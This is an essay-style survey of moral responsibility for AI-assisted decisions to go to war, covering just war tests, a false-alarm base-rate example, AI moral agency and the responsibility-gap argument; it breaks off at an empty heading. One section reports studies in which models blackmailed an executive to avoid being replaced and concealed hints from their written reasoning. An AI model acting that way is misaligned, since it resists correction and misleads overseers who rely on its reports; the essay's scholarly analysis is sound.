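# Moral responsibility for decisions to go to war when AI systems advise or act

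## AI advice in decisions to use force, and what responsibility requires

Moral responsibility for war concerns who must answer for a state's decision to start or join an armed conflict, and on what grounds. Scholars call this decision the resort to force, to distinguish it from how armies fight once a war has begun. Traditionally, people have made the decision, as when a leader or cabinet concludes that an attack is coming or that an ally needs help, and orders armed forces to act. States are now beginning to use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess threats, forecast an adversary's actions and compare possible responses, and the results can shape the decision.

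If a state decides with the help of AI to fight a war it should not have fought, blame could fall on the AI system, the leaders and officials who relied on it, the firm that supplied it, the state as a whole, its citizens, or any international organisation that backed the action. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which someone should be held responsible for the harm but nobody justly can be. Whether AI creates such a gap depends on what the systems do in the decision and on what responsibility requires.

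### Two routes into the decision

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a collection of research articles on the subject, describes two general ways AI could contribute to the resort to force.

In a decision-support system, AI supplies predictions, assessments or recommendations, and people make the final decision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term broadly to any software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. Its case studies deal with resupplying ammunition and planning daily air sorties. In decisions to use force, the relevant outputs would include an estimate that a neighbour will attack within the month, or a ranking of possible responses.

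Leaders can receive AI advice without using an AI system themselves. In *AI and expertise*, published in a CIA journal, Martin (a pen name) writes that decision-makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service that can observe what they cannot. When that service uses AI, its analysts in turn delegate part of the task to software. A prime minister may then read a sentence in a briefing without knowing that a machine drafted it.

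The other route is automated self-defence, in which sensors register an event, software classifies it as an attack, and the system strikes back without a further human decision. The other side, or its own automated systems, may then treat the response as the start of a war. Erskine and Miller give as examples autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles whose encounters escalate, and automatic replies to cyber attacks. People still make a decision, but they do so earlier, when they authorise the system and set the conditions under which it may act.

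Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have given similar assurances. These commitments do not restrict the use of AI to inform those decisions. The United States already uses semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*), and AI could change how officials process, verify and present the warnings. A president might keep sole authority to launch and still depend on software for nearly all the information about a supposed attack.

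Time pressure also makes the two routes more alike. Tong Zhao, a Princeton security scholar quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. A person with four minutes and a single source of information still makes the decision, but can exercise little independent judgment.

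### What is documented and what is anticipated

The most fully described trial took place in Afghanistan. In October 2019, as NATO forces shrank and Taliban attacks increased, a small team of US intelligence officers began work on Raven Sentry, a neural network (a program that learns statistical patterns from examples) designed to estimate the risk of attacks on district and provincial centres and the likely number of casualties. According to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*, the team trained it on three declassified databases of past attacks and connected it to commercial geographical data and open-source reports. Some of the patterns were simple, such as attacks being more likely above 4°C and on dry nights with little moonlight. Several unusual signs usually had to coincide before an area crossed the risk threshold and the system issued a warning. Analysts could then direct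 spy satellites or intercepts at the area.

According to Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the experiment, Raven Sentry had reached 70 per cent accuracy by October 2020, which was about the level of human analysts, and it worked much faster. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms, and a government deciding on war would need to know the rate of each. Raven Sentry also forecast attacks in a war that was already eighteen years old, where they were frequent enough to learn from. This evidence comes from the conduct of war, so it bears on the resort to force only by showing that machine forecasts of attack are technically possible. Spahr concluded that the system made analysts more efficient but could not replace them, and he expected adversaries to learn to corrupt its data.

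Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, makes a claim that bears more closely on the resort to force. It says it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty, for a US government client. Its software draws on more than 5,000 streams of open data, including satellite images and news in 250 languages. The company's founder, Anshu Roy, told The National that his team had looked at details as fine as local business transactions (*Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?*, 2023). The Star's *US intelligence agencies' embrace of generative AI is at once wary and urgent* (2024) describes the forecast but cites no independent check. Even if the claim is accurate, one correct forecast cannot show that 80 per cent was the right probability. Outsiders would need the company's whole record to judge that, including any invasions it predicted that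 never happened. Predicting another state's war also falls short of advising a government to fight one.

The use of AI is best documented in general intelligence analysis. By 2024, according to The Star, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built tool that summarises unclassified and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions. The CIA has since produced an intelligence report written without humans, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The article also reports a forecast by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, that "AI co-workers" will be part of all its analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* says they are meant to help draft assessments, check findings and spot trends, while humans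 keep the important decisions.

Officials also have a growing choice of conflict forecasts. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that a new system at RAND, an American think-tank, put the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026 at 20 per cent, without classified intelligence or the human vetting that government clients normally get. A centre at the German armed forces' university in Munich is building a "prediction hub" for the defence ministry. The EU's diplomatic service uses a forecasting model called VIEWS, and the Dutch foreign ministry uses another called CAST. These tools estimate where violence will break out, and could inform decisions to send aid or evacuate an embassy as easily as decisions to intervene.

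There is almost no public evidence of AI advising a government on whether to start a war. Erskine and Miller believe that its direct use in such decisions is "imminent and inevitable", since AI already informs so many other decisions and no state wants to fall behind its rivals, but they concede that their proposal "remains speculative". Zhao similarly writes that major powers use AI in war games, but that it is uncertain how far AI has entered real military decisions. This lack of evidence is hard to interpret because governments rarely publish how they deliberated about war.

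Two press articles from September 2026 come closest to an exception. Greenbaum (2026), in *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'*, wrote that false information from a chatbot had reportedly entered a US intelligence report. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) appeared a week later and probably concerns the same episode, though this is unconfirmed. If the accounts are accurate, the error entered through intelligence analysis, which Erskine and Miller already count as an indirect influence on the resort to force. For now, the episode should be treated only as a reported near miss. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that the US commander in the 2026 Iran war acknowledged the use of "advanced AI tools", but this is evidence about the conduct of a war that had already begun.

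### Which moral tests call for predictions

The just war tradition in ethics sets conditions that a state must meet before it may resort to force. Four of them matter most for AI advice, and judging whether they are met requires the kind of information a machine might supply.

A state must have a just cause for going to war, above all defence of itself or others against aggression. Many theorists also accept the protection of people from mass atrocities. The United Nations Charter similarly prohibits force between states but preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". When an attack has already happened, the state needs to determine what happened and who did it. Some states and lawyers also accept anticipatory self-defence, the use of force against an attack that has not yet begun. The justification then depends on a prediction of what another government will do.

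War must also be a last resort, which requires estimating whether talks, sanctions or waiting would achieve the same end. Proportionality forbids a war whose expected harm outweighs the good it seeks, so someone has to project deaths, destruction and escalation, as well as the results of doing nothing. There must also be a reasonable chance of success. Even this test, which looks the most purely predictive, requires first deciding what would count as success. Software built for a narrower job will not make that choice. The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that wartime targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory.

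Each test therefore depends partly on forecasts and partly on moral judgment. Suppose a model soundly estimates a 40 per cent chance of an attack within a month. Whether that is enough to justify killing people first is a moral question, and improving the model's accuracy would not settle it.

Better predictions could still lead to better decisions, including decisions not to fight. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that in a nuclear crisis, AI might help leaders notice that an adversary is acting out of fear and that the leaders' own moves have contributed to that fear. Their argument appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs edited by Erskine. It rests on thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, so it shows only that AI could help in this way. In the same collection, the lawyer Ashley Deeks lists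 how the advice could go wrong: developers may train a system badly, another state may poison its data, or two AI systems may interact in ways nobody intended.

### Senses of responsibility and conditions of blame

People who argue about responsibility for AI often mean different things by the word. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to do, prevent or refrain from something. A defence minister has it when she must ensure that her officials test a warning system before anyone relies on it. Backward-looking responsibility is answerability or blame for something already done or left undone. The usual link between the two is a failure to carry out the duty. If the minister skips the tests and a false alarm misleads the government, her neglect is a ground for blaming her.

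Backward-looking responsibility should be distinguished from several related ideas. Causing a harm only means contributing to it, which a storm or a broken sensor can do. Being answerable for a harm means owing others an explanation, which may turn out to be a good one. A person is blameworthy when the explanation is inadequate and censure or punishment is fitting. A person can also owe compensation without being blameworthy. In a well-known example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone would blame him, but most people think he should pay for the furniture.

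Blame has the most demanding conditions. It requires a moral agent, a being or body able to understand moral requirements, weigh reasons and act on them. The agent must have had some control over what happened, and must either have known what it was doing or have been ignorant through its own fault. The control and knowledge conditions go back at least to Aristotle, who held that compulsion and ignorance make an act involuntary, but recognized that some people are to blame for not knowing.

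Control over a decision to use force comes in degrees. A cabinet with a week to deliberate has more control than one with ten minutes. In automated self-defence, nobody controls the moment of response, so any human control must come earlier, through the choice to switch the system on and the limits its operators set.

AI advice strains the knowledge condition most. Ignorance is culpable when someone could and should have found something out. Blame then traces back to the earlier lapse, such as never asking how often a system had been wrong. But many AI systems are opaque even to their designers, so an official may ask every sensible question and still not learn why the system reached its result. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and neglect evidence against it, also makes people less likely to ask. It is a further question whether officials are excused because this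 tendency is common, or whether high office gives them a duty to guard against it.

### The false-warning case

An invented example lets us ask these questions about particular people and bodies. A supplier builds an AI system that looks for signs that a neighbouring state is preparing to attack, and officials install it. The system raises an alert that an attack is imminent, and an intelligence agency passes the alert to a three-member war cabinet. The cabinet orders a strike on the neighbour, which had not planned an attack. The legislature approves the strike, and an alliance supports it.

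The system in this false-warning case is a decision-support system because people make the final decision. The only available just cause is anticipatory self-defence, which depends on the alert.

Two figures describe the system's performance. It detects 90 per cent of real attack preparations, and it raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet periods, meaning stretches of time in which the neighbour is preparing nothing. A minister who hears "90 per cent" might take it for the chance that an attack is on its way. It is the chance of an alert given that preparations are under way, which is a different quantity. The chance of real preparations given an alert depends also on how common such preparations are. If *p* is the share of periods in which they occur, then:

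chance of real preparations, given an alert = 0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

If the neighbour prepares an attack in 10 of 1,000 periods, the system detects 9 of them and raises about 50 false alarms in the 990 quiet periods. Of about 59 alerts, 9 are correct, or about 15 per cent. That share would rise to two-thirds if the neighbour prepared an attack in 100 of the 1,000 periods, and fall below 2 per cent if it did so in only one.

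Nobody can look up *p* for a particular neighbour, because wars between states are rare and conditions change. Independent evidence, such as intercepted orders or the absence of troop movements, can raise or lower the estimate before or after an alert arrives. A system that performs exactly to this specification will still raise a false alarm in one of every twenty quiet periods. If a period lasts a week, that means two or three false alarms in a year of complete peace.

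## Whether an AI adviser can be a moral agent

If an AI system's false alarm starts a war, some people will blame the system. That makes sense only if the system is a moral agent. A faulty smoke detector can empty a building, but nobody can justly blame it, because it doesn't understand how an evacuation affects people and can't take those effects into account. Philosophers disagree about what a machine would need before it could justly be blamed.

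### Erskine's test

In 2024 Toni Erskine, the political theorist who edited the policy briefs on AI and the resort to force, proposed a test of moral agency that applies to people, organisations and machines. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, which means gathering information and considering the likely consequences of its options. It must also be able to reflect on its own reasons for preferring one option, and to act on the result. Others can reasonably expect an agent with these capacities to understand moral requirements and conform to them. A moral agent can still act immorally, and we can condemn a president who plans a war of conquest because he has these capacities.

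A moral agent may still have an excuse for a particular act. Erskine gives the example of a soldier who shoots a civilian because someone is holding a gun to the soldier's head.

Erskine sets a low threshold for moral agency. She draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that we treat most adults as moral agents even though human beings have limited rationality, knowledge and independence. Erskine also counts most states and many other organisations as moral agents, because their procedures let them weigh information, reach decisions that differ from their members' own views, and revise their rules. An organisation itself has no feelings, so if it can bear duties, a lack of feeling does not by itself disqualify a machine, and a machine moral agent is conceivable.

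Erskine argues that a machine must also have reflexive autonomy to be a moral agent, meaning that it can examine and revise the aims and rules on which it acts. Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without supervision. The Phalanx, which defends warships, can search for, track and engage a target unaided, but Erskine regards it as autonomous only in a very weak sense because it merely reacts as its programmers arranged. Until a machine has reflexive autonomy, she argues, its plans and preferences remain those of its engineers, programmers and operators. She holds that no present system has it, and takes no position on whether one ever could.

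It is hard to say how much revision this requires. No one's first values are entirely her own choice. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares a system's designer to a parent, who helps shape a child but is not normally responsible for what the child does as an adult. A machine therefore cannot be disqualified as a moral agent just because someone else supplied its aims. Erskine also cannot require the machine to have overhauled those aims, since many adults have never seriously questioned theirs. The hurdle makes most sense if it requires only that the machine be able to reject an aim for a reason, whether or not it ever does.

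### Looser and stricter tests

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require much less of a moral agent. To count as an agent, something must respond to its surroundings by changing state (interactivity), and be able to change state without an outside stimulus (autonomy) and change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which an observer describes it. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. They call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on its observable behaviour, and evil if any action violates it.

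The alert system in the false-warning case is interactive because new satellite images change its estimate. It is autonomous in their sense if it also revises its estimates between deliveries of data. Whether it is adaptable depends on an engineering choice. It is adaptable if it retrains itself on each week's results, but not if officials have frozen its rules. Suppose it does retrain itself, and the threshold forbids any alert when the neighbour is preparing nothing. Its first false alarm then makes it evil, even though its specification allows for false alarms.

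Floridi and Sanders accept such results because they separate moral agency from responsibility, and say that their agents need not have free will or mental states. A parliamentary inquiry could use their account to identify a source of harm that someone should switch off or repair, but not to decide whom to blame. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects to separating agency from responsibility. In her view, to identify someone as a moral agent is already to treat her as a fitting target of praise or blame, and acting without human help is not enough to make something a moral agent, since a tornado can do that too.

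List's own account is closer to Erskine's. He starts from group agents, which are organisations such as firms and states that pursue goals in their own right, and suggests that they are already a kind of artificial intelligence, made of people and procedures instead of electronics. An intentional agent is anything that has goals and representations of the world and can act on both. It is fit to be held responsible only if it also meets the knowledge and control conditions of blame and is a moral agent, able to judge what is right or permissible and respond appropriately to those judgments.

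List adds that wanting to find someone responsible is not evidence that these conditions hold. A hurricane that causes great damage is not morally responsible for it, even if no human was at fault.

The alert system is not a moral agent by List's standard, because it estimates whether an attack is coming and makes no judgment about whether killing people to prevent one would be right. It might do better on the knowledge condition, since it may process more evidence than any minister could read. But even a far more capable adviser would meet the control condition only for its advice, because the cabinet decides whether to strike. A human intelligence chief who gave the same warning carelessly would be to blame for the warning, and perhaps for helping to bring about the war, but the ministers would still have made the decision.

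Véliz argues that moral agency requires sentience, which no improvement in reasoning could provide. By sentience she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. An agent acts morally only if it acts for moral reasons, and a reason is something that matters to the agent. She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which has no idea what aching is like and is following an instruction. Similarly, a system could include 10,000 expected deaths in its calculations without understanding why they count against a war. Véliz also points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments, but who feel no remorse or sympathy and, in her view, cannot appreciate morality.

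In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that feeling is one way to learn what matters, but there may be others. We use a third-person concept of pain when someone else is hurt, and we understand that making an octopus suffer is wrong even though we cannot imagine what being an octopus is like. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or may have other deficits in governing themselves. Semler acknowledges a weakness in her human examples, which is that the people in them all feel something, and Véliz requires acquaintance with only some kinds of pain. Semler answers that her opponents must explain what that minimum of feeling contributes if an agent without it could recognise every relevant consideration and act accordingly.

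The dispute between Véliz and List shows a weak point in Erskine's argument from organisations to machines. A state has no feelings of its own, but it deliberates through people who do. Someone who agrees with Véliz could therefore accept that states are moral agents and still deny that an unfeeling machine could be one. List thinks it doesn't matter how an agent produces its responses to moral reasons, as long as the agent as a whole responds to them. The example of organisations does not prove that claim.

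Another test is whether anyone could meaningfully punish the agent. In a passage about autonomous weapons that List quotes, Robert Sparrow argues that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. He is writing about the conduct of war, but his point would apply equally to an adviser. Véliz agrees that locking up a robot would be "mere staging", since losing freedom punishes only a being that values freedom. Officials could retrain the alert system after the war, but that would repair the system rather than punish it.

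Whether an agent can be punished is a doubtful test of whether it can be blamed. A minister who dies before an inquiry publishes its findings cannot be punished but may still have been at fault. Courts also fine companies, which do not suffer. If setting back a company's aims is enough to punish it, a machine with its own aims might be punishable in the same way.

### Where the verdicts part

Erskine, List, Véliz and Sparrow would all agree that the alert system is not morally responsible. They start to disagree when the adviser is more capable. One example is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that writes an assessment for the cabinet and answers the ministers' objections. Another is a hypothetical later machine that could reject the aims its makers gave it, for reasons it can defend, and still feel nothing.

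| Test | Language-model adviser | Unfeeling adviser that can revise its aims |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Qualifies if it can change its own rules | Qualifies |
| Erskine | Does not qualify | Could qualify |
| List | An empirical question; existing systems fell short in 2021 | Could qualify |
| Véliz | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| Punishment | Does not qualify | Qualifies only if frustrating its aims counts as punishment |

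Some writers doubt that the second adviser is worth planning for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Reasoning*, Kaurin and Hart (2020) argue that even the most sophisticated AI is an instrument of war, on a continuum with swords and chariots, and see strong reason to think that this will not change soon. But things on the same continuum can differ in whether they are morally responsible, as infants do from the adults they gradually become. To judge whether a particular system is a moral agent, we have to look at what it can do.

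### Evidence from recent AI systems

Erskine describes algorithms as a static snapshot of the shared understandings of the people and institutions that make them. She infers that machines would remain cut off from the changing norms that guide human beings. Her description fits a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which normally stay fixed between updates. It fits a working adviser less well, because a model whose parameters haven't changed can still give different advice from yesterday's after reading this morning's diplomatic statements.

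In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to help change its own parameters. The model wrote study material and instructions for its further training, and the researchers then used these to update its parameters. It earned a reward when an update improved its performance on a task. But the researchers had decided what counted as an improvement, and nothing in the procedure let the model reject that standard. The model could therefore meet Floridi and Sanders's condition of adaptability and still lack reflexive autonomy.

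Erskine and Miller go further about language models, claiming that they appear to deliberate, understand and reflect on themselves but can do none of these things. The models, they write, simply predict which symbol is likely to follow in a series. That describes the output but leaves open what kind of computation produces it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, as it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that, before the model began a second line, its internal activity corresponded to words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", so the planned ending had helped to shape the words before it.

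It is misleading to say that a model is "simply predicting" if that means it never looks ahead. But planning is only part of deliberation. A chess program can search many moves ahead without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile, and planning a rhyme a few words in advance falls far short of deliberating about whether to go to war.

The evidence on self-reflection is mixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted activity patterns representing particular concepts into Anthropic's models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best-performing model detected and named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials, but some of its reports evidently depended on its internal states, which imitation of human talk about thoughts would not explain.

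An adviser's account of its reasons may also be incomplete. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. The hint appeared in the model's written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. This matters for List's account because he expects a responsible agent to be "conversable", a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, meaning that others can challenge its actions and receive reasons in reply. A cabinet could have a fluent exchange with an adviser without learning what produced its recommendation. People misreport their own motives too, so unreliable reports do not disqualify a machine, but they do make a good conversation weak evidence that it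 meets List's condition.

Models can also pursue goals against the wishes of the people they work for. Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave 16 models control of email in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often blackmailed him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway.

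The experiment shows that the models could connect a goal, a threat and a means, and could apply a moral word correctly. It does not establish that they were guilty agents who knew better, because the researchers had built the scenario to leave few other ways out, and the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Their disobedience does not establish reflexive autonomy, since a software fault can also defeat its designer's intentions. Better evidence would be a model that gave up an aim for a stated reason, kept to the change in unrelated situations where this put it at a disadvantage, and could be persuaded by argument to reverse it. Researchers would also need to show that the stated reason had caused the change, and that training had not just rewarded that kind of performance. Even this would not satisfy Véliz, because no finding about planning or goals shows that a system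 feels anything.

### Duties, blame and moral concern

People who ask whether an AI system is "like us" often conflate three questions: whether it can have duties, whether anyone can justly blame it, and whether it is a moral patient, meaning a being owed moral concern for its own sake. The answers can differ. A baby is a moral patient with no duties. A state, on Erskine's view, has duties and can be at fault, but matters morally only because of the people in it. Erskine and Semler both allow that a machine moral agent without feelings might have duties without being a moral patient.

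Duties and blame are more closely connected, though someone who breaks a duty may have an excuse. There is also a looser sense of "should" that involves no duty. For example, saying that the alert system should detect 90 per cent of real attack preparations can mean that its supplier promised this. If the system detects only 60 per cent, it has failed to meet a specification, and any duty that was broken belonged to the supplier or to the officials who did not check.

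People easily feel moral concern for the wrong things. Erskine recounts a test of a mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect, which lost a leg each time it set off a mine and then dragged itself onward. When it had one leg left, the colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane. The robot was quite simple, and nothing suggests that it could suffer. Erskine worries that people who readily attribute feelings to a machine will also attribute responsibility to it, an error she calls misplaced responsibility.

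The opposite mistake would be to treat a future adviser as a moral agent because scientists had found good evidence that it could suffer. List thinks that consciousness might give a machine a stronger moral status, though he regards the possibility as very hypothetical. Officials might then wrong the adviser by deleting it after the war, but that would not make it share the blame for the war, any more than a frightened guard dog shares the blame for a bad order. Sentience might be necessary for moral agency, as Véliz believes, but nobody in this debate thinks it is sufficient.

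### Legal duties without moral agency

Legislators could impose duties directly on AI systems before philosophers agree on whether those systems can be moral agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay et al., 2025) proposes such duties for AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. In high-stakes settings such as government, developers would have to design these agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the people they serve demand them. The proposal relies on current systems' ability to read and apply laws written in ordinary language, and it does not require the agents to feel guilt or to have chosen their own values.

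Such duties could still affect decisions to use force. A law-following adviser might refuse to draft a pretext for an attack, or to help officials bypass a legislature whose consent the constitution requires. In the false-warning case, the quality of its advice would depend on its facts. If it took the alert as proof of an imminent attack, it might call the strike lawful under the view that anticipatory self-defence is legal. If it also knew how rarely the neighbour prepares an attack, it should report that the alert was probably false and the legal case weak.

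A machine that breaks a legal duty will not feel the sanction, so the law has to hold someone else liable. List reports a suggestion from private law that an owner could be liable, much as an employer can be for an employee, if a system behaves unreasonably by an objective standard while serving the owner's purposes. The machine's duty would then be a standard for judging the people who deployed it. A 2017 European Parliament report went further and recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons", under which robots would themselves have to make good the damage they cause. Robots would need assets or insurance to do so, and compensation paid by a robot would not show that its operators were blameless.

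List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) considers the first option too onerous because of the technical difficulties and because a system's quality can be checked in other ways. He argues that the second can work only by applying existing principles of group responsibility, so AI would need no special principle.

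### Whether a machine moral agent would show restraint

Erskine warns against assuming that a genuine machine moral agent, if someone built one, would share human reasons for holding back from war. Fellow feeling with the enemy has played a large part in just war thinking, and an agent without emotions would have none. She also expects that it would not take part in the social life that makes people want others to see them as law-abiding. Since it could not suffer, it would have no selfish interest in a bargain under which each side spares the other.

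Her argument about bargains is hasty. States do not feel pain either, but they keep agreements to protect their territory and trade. A machine with its own aims might likewise show restraint in exchange for others not obstructing those aims. It might also show restraint without a bargain. Semler points out that an unfeeling agent could still want others to be well off, and that Kantians ground morality in reason rather than feeling.

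Emotion pushes people towards war as well as away from it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they lack fear and frustration. His argument concerns the conduct of war, but fear also distorts decisions to start one. However, ministers who order a strike know that their own families may die in retaliation. An AI adviser could include those deaths in its forecast, but it would not share the danger.

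War games offer some indirect evidence. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders in simulated nuclear crises. At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games. This fits Erskine's worry that human inhibitions may not carry over to machines. But no one died in the games, and the models learned from human writing about strategy, so their choices may reflect that writing more than any non-human way of reasoning. The models also were not moral agents by Erskine's test, so their conduct cannot show how a moral agent would behave.

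Erskine's strongest point, which does not depend on emotion, is that an agent with reflexive autonomy can reject the norms its makers gave it, including norms of restraint. List describes two ways to build moral behaviour into a machine: programming constraints or training it on examples of good decisions. A machine that cannot revise what it was given in either way lacks reflexive autonomy and is still a tool by Erskine's test. If it can, its makers cannot be sure it will follow their rules. A government that wants dependable restraint therefore has a reason not to want a moral agent as its adviser.

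## The argument that no one is responsible, and its critics

Nobody can justly blame the alert system in the false-warning case, so blame for the war would ordinarily fall on the people who built the system or acted on its output. According to the responsibility-gap argument, blaming them may be unjust too. Matthias named the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) and applied it to machines that learn. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow used it to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow and most of his critics write about the conduct of war, and some parts of the argument apply to the resort to force better than others.

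### Machines that outgrow their manuals

Matthias starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility between a machine's maker and its operator. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it, and she accepts responsibility by using it as described. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

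A manual cannot describe a machine this way if the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Nor could it have removed such errors beforehand, because the system learns by making them. Even with a proof that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, no one could predict what the lifts will do on a given day.

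Another of Matthias's examples is closer to an attack-warning system. A program diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places that have no experienced pathologist, so no expert can check each diagnosis. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also means more false alarms, and Matthias thinks this was the best they could do. Designers of attack-warning systems face the same trade-off, but a false alarm from their system can start a war, whereas a false diagnosis causes distress and expense, so neither kind of error is clearly safer for them.

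Sparrow's central case is an aircraft, directed by an AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not malfunctioned and has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who acted on those reasons would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI system does so.

Combined and reworded to cover decisions for war, the argument runs as follows:

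1. We can justly blame someone for a harm only if that person had enough control over what caused it, and knew or should have known what might happen.
2. The makers and users of a sufficiently autonomous learning system lack that control or knowledge over particular things it does.
3. We cannot justly blame the system.
4. There is nobody else to blame.
5. So there is nobody whom we can justly blame for the harm.
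6. Deaths in war call for someone whom we can justly hold responsible.
7. So such a system leaves a responsibility gap, and it is wrong to wage war by means that typically do this.

### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow accepts that careless programmers are to blame for what their weapons do. But if the manufacturer warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer takes over the responsibility. And if a system learns from its surroundings, its choices may reflect that experience more than its original programming. Like List, Sparrow compares the makers of such a system with the parents of a grown-up child.

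The commander who sent the weapon is a more natural candidate for responsibility, and the one armed forces prefer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks this comparison works as long as a weapon's autonomy only means it is hard to predict. But armies want these weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well. If a weapon really chooses its targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible for choices she did not control.

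That leaves the machine, which Sparrow rules out because it cannot suffer punishment. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to fight in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He thinks it would be unfair to the commander to simply declare her responsible in such cases, but also unfair to the dead to hold nobody responsible.

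Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight, and nobody hesitates to hold Kony responsible for the people they killed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is only nearly competent to do it is negligent, as it would be to let a learner driver drive alone. Sparrow treats the commander's lack of control over the child as an excuse, but it is part of what makes the decision to use the child as a soldier wrong.

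This seems right about child soldiers. Sparrow's argument then applies only to cases in which handing the task to the machine was reasonable and the result was still terrible.

### Why deaths in war need someone to answer for them

Sparrow objects to means of fighting that typically leave nobody responsible for deaths, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and does not claim that every unexplained death makes a war unjust. But if nobody need answer for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and for what reasons. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes unless they can identify the people who committed them.

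These reasons apply at least as strongly to starting a war, because whoever starts one unjustly is involved in all the deaths that follow. The word "typically" is harder to apply. A weapon may fire often enough to have typical results, whereas a government could depend on a warning system for decades and go to war once. So we would have to ask whether anyone would be answerable if the system failed, without waiting for a record of failures.

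*Robots and Respect*, a 2016 reply to a later version of Sparrow's argument, disputes the appeal to respect. It argues that autonomous weapons convey the same attitude towards the enemy as accepted weapons do, so there is no moral difference between them on that point.

The argument is also ambiguous about what deaths in war call for, a more serious problem that I think defeats it as it stands.

Relatives who ask who decided and why are asking for someone who can answer for the decision. The first five steps show at most that nobody is blameworthy, so someone could still be answerable. If deaths in war require only that someone can answer for them, Sparrow's conclusion does not follow. He would need to show that such deaths require someone to blame, even when everyone has acted reasonably.

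### Four kinds of gap

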